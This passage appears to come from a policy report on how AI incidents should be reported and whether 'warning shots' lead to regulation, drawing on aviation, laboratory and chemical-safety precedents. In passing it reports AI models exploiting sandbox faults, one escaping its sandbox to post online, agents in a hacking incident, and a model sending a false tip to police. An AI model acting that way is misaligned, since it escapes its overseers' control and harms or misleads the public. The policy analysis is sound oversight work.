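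| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Every binding rule in the twelve cases followed at least partial attribution | Good |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Lost hospital records made the Sverdlovsk outbreak harder to explain | Good |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of legal protection, up from 15 | Moderate |
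| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Nobody went back to check the Birmingham laboratory after approving it | Good |

The lesson about near misses is probably the most urgent. In August, Anthropic said it had found several faults in its own sandboxes that models had used without compromising any outside system. The state laws probably do not require developers to report such faults, although these are the kind of warning that OpenAI missed in May and June. But regulators should not rank developers by how many faults they report, because the developer that reports most honestly might then look the most dangerous.

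*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents. It considers whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency. Experience in aviation supports sending reports, at least of minor events, to an agency that cannot punish the person reporting.

METR wants outside experts who investigate incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would go well beyond the limited review of the Hugging Face attack. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

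Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, want to require developers to report more kinds of incident. These would include theft of a model or loss of control, even if nobody was harmed, and unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or a security failure. They want reports to be detailed enough to inform officials' decisions, though a developer still dealing with an incident could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to revise the reporting rules as the technology changes.

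The historical record supports giving agencies such powers. Britain in 1981 and the United States in 2017 wrote new laboratory rules without a new statute because earlier laws allowed it. But successive administrations have rewritten the American chemical accident rules, while the duty to report toxic releases publicly, which Congress wrote into the law itself, has lasted better. For AI, a legislature could write the basic duty to report into the statute and let the agency define which events trigger it.

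### When a candid report becomes evidence

A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that the same facts could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes safe harbours that would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system.

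A broad safe harbour would conflict with Klonick's call for liability. Hugging Face lost credentials and private code through no choice of its own. The prospect of paying for such losses gives developers a reason to seal their sandboxes, and a broad safe harbour would weaken that incentive.

The Chemical Safety Board's conclusions cannot be used in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue. Aviation's immunity is also narrow, since it excludes accidents and crimes. A compromise like the Board's rule could keep an AI developer's report out of court while leaving the developer liable for the harm.

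The timing of reports is harder to settle. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so a safe harbour that required prompt reports after discovery might have covered the company. A law would also need to require monitoring, because otherwise it would reward developers for not looking for incidents.

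### Do warning shots lead to useful rules?

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an incident that reveals a danger while there is still time to act. Some experts had expected that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would move policymakers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

Many people think the Hugging Face attack can serve that purpose. The researcher Theo Bearman called it "a quintessential warning shot" in a Common Dreams article. Arnold and Llerena expect future incidents to inform policy and help create political consensus. *Preparing for a warning shot* says this might work because an incident lets politicians respond to a demonstrated failure instead of a forecast. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". But it warns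 that governments may respond badly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more doubtful in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that each new escape attempt will seem like old news, and that an AI clumsy enough to get caught will not convince people that a far more capable one could kill everyone. They also doubt that developers can learn from failures the way NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire, because nobody understands a model as well as engineers understand a spacecraft.

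In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues against the idea that small disasters will win easy support for AI safety, writing that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone." Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, adds that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact", so someone else can see the same event as a minor bug. Thallam and Miotti, for example, drew very different lessons from the summer's incidents.

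The response to the 2026 incidents only partly fits the sceptics' predictions. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists earlier events that drew little reaction. In April, for example, Anthropic reported deep in a 244-page document that a model had escaped its sandbox and posted on public websites. The July attack, by contrast, led to official letters, subpoenas and federal guidance, though no clear new binding rule by early December. The article suggests that the attack drew this response partly because the developers themselves said it mattered.

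The investigations partly support both sides of the debate over whether developers can learn from failure. OpenAI traced much of its agents' behaviour to faults in its test and its training, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite COVID-19, after which dangerous virus research continued largely unrestricted. The United States banned federal funding for some of it more than six years after the pandemic began. This suggests that a warning can affect policy long after people have concluded that governments ignored it, but AI policy may not be able to wait that long.

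Much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria for an effective warning shot, including that people blame AI for the event, that it turns them against further development and that a policy is ready. People have blamed AI for the Hugging Face attack, but it has not clearly turned them against further development. The authors think it quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response, and the response they want is a halt to work on more capable general AI.

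The laboratory record is fairly encouraging for more modest aims, such as reporting duties and sandbox standards, especially where officials had a proposal ready. It offers little support for expecting a worldwide halt. The nearest precedent is the removal of smallpox virus from almost every laboratory that held it, which happened when hardly anyone still had a use for the virus.
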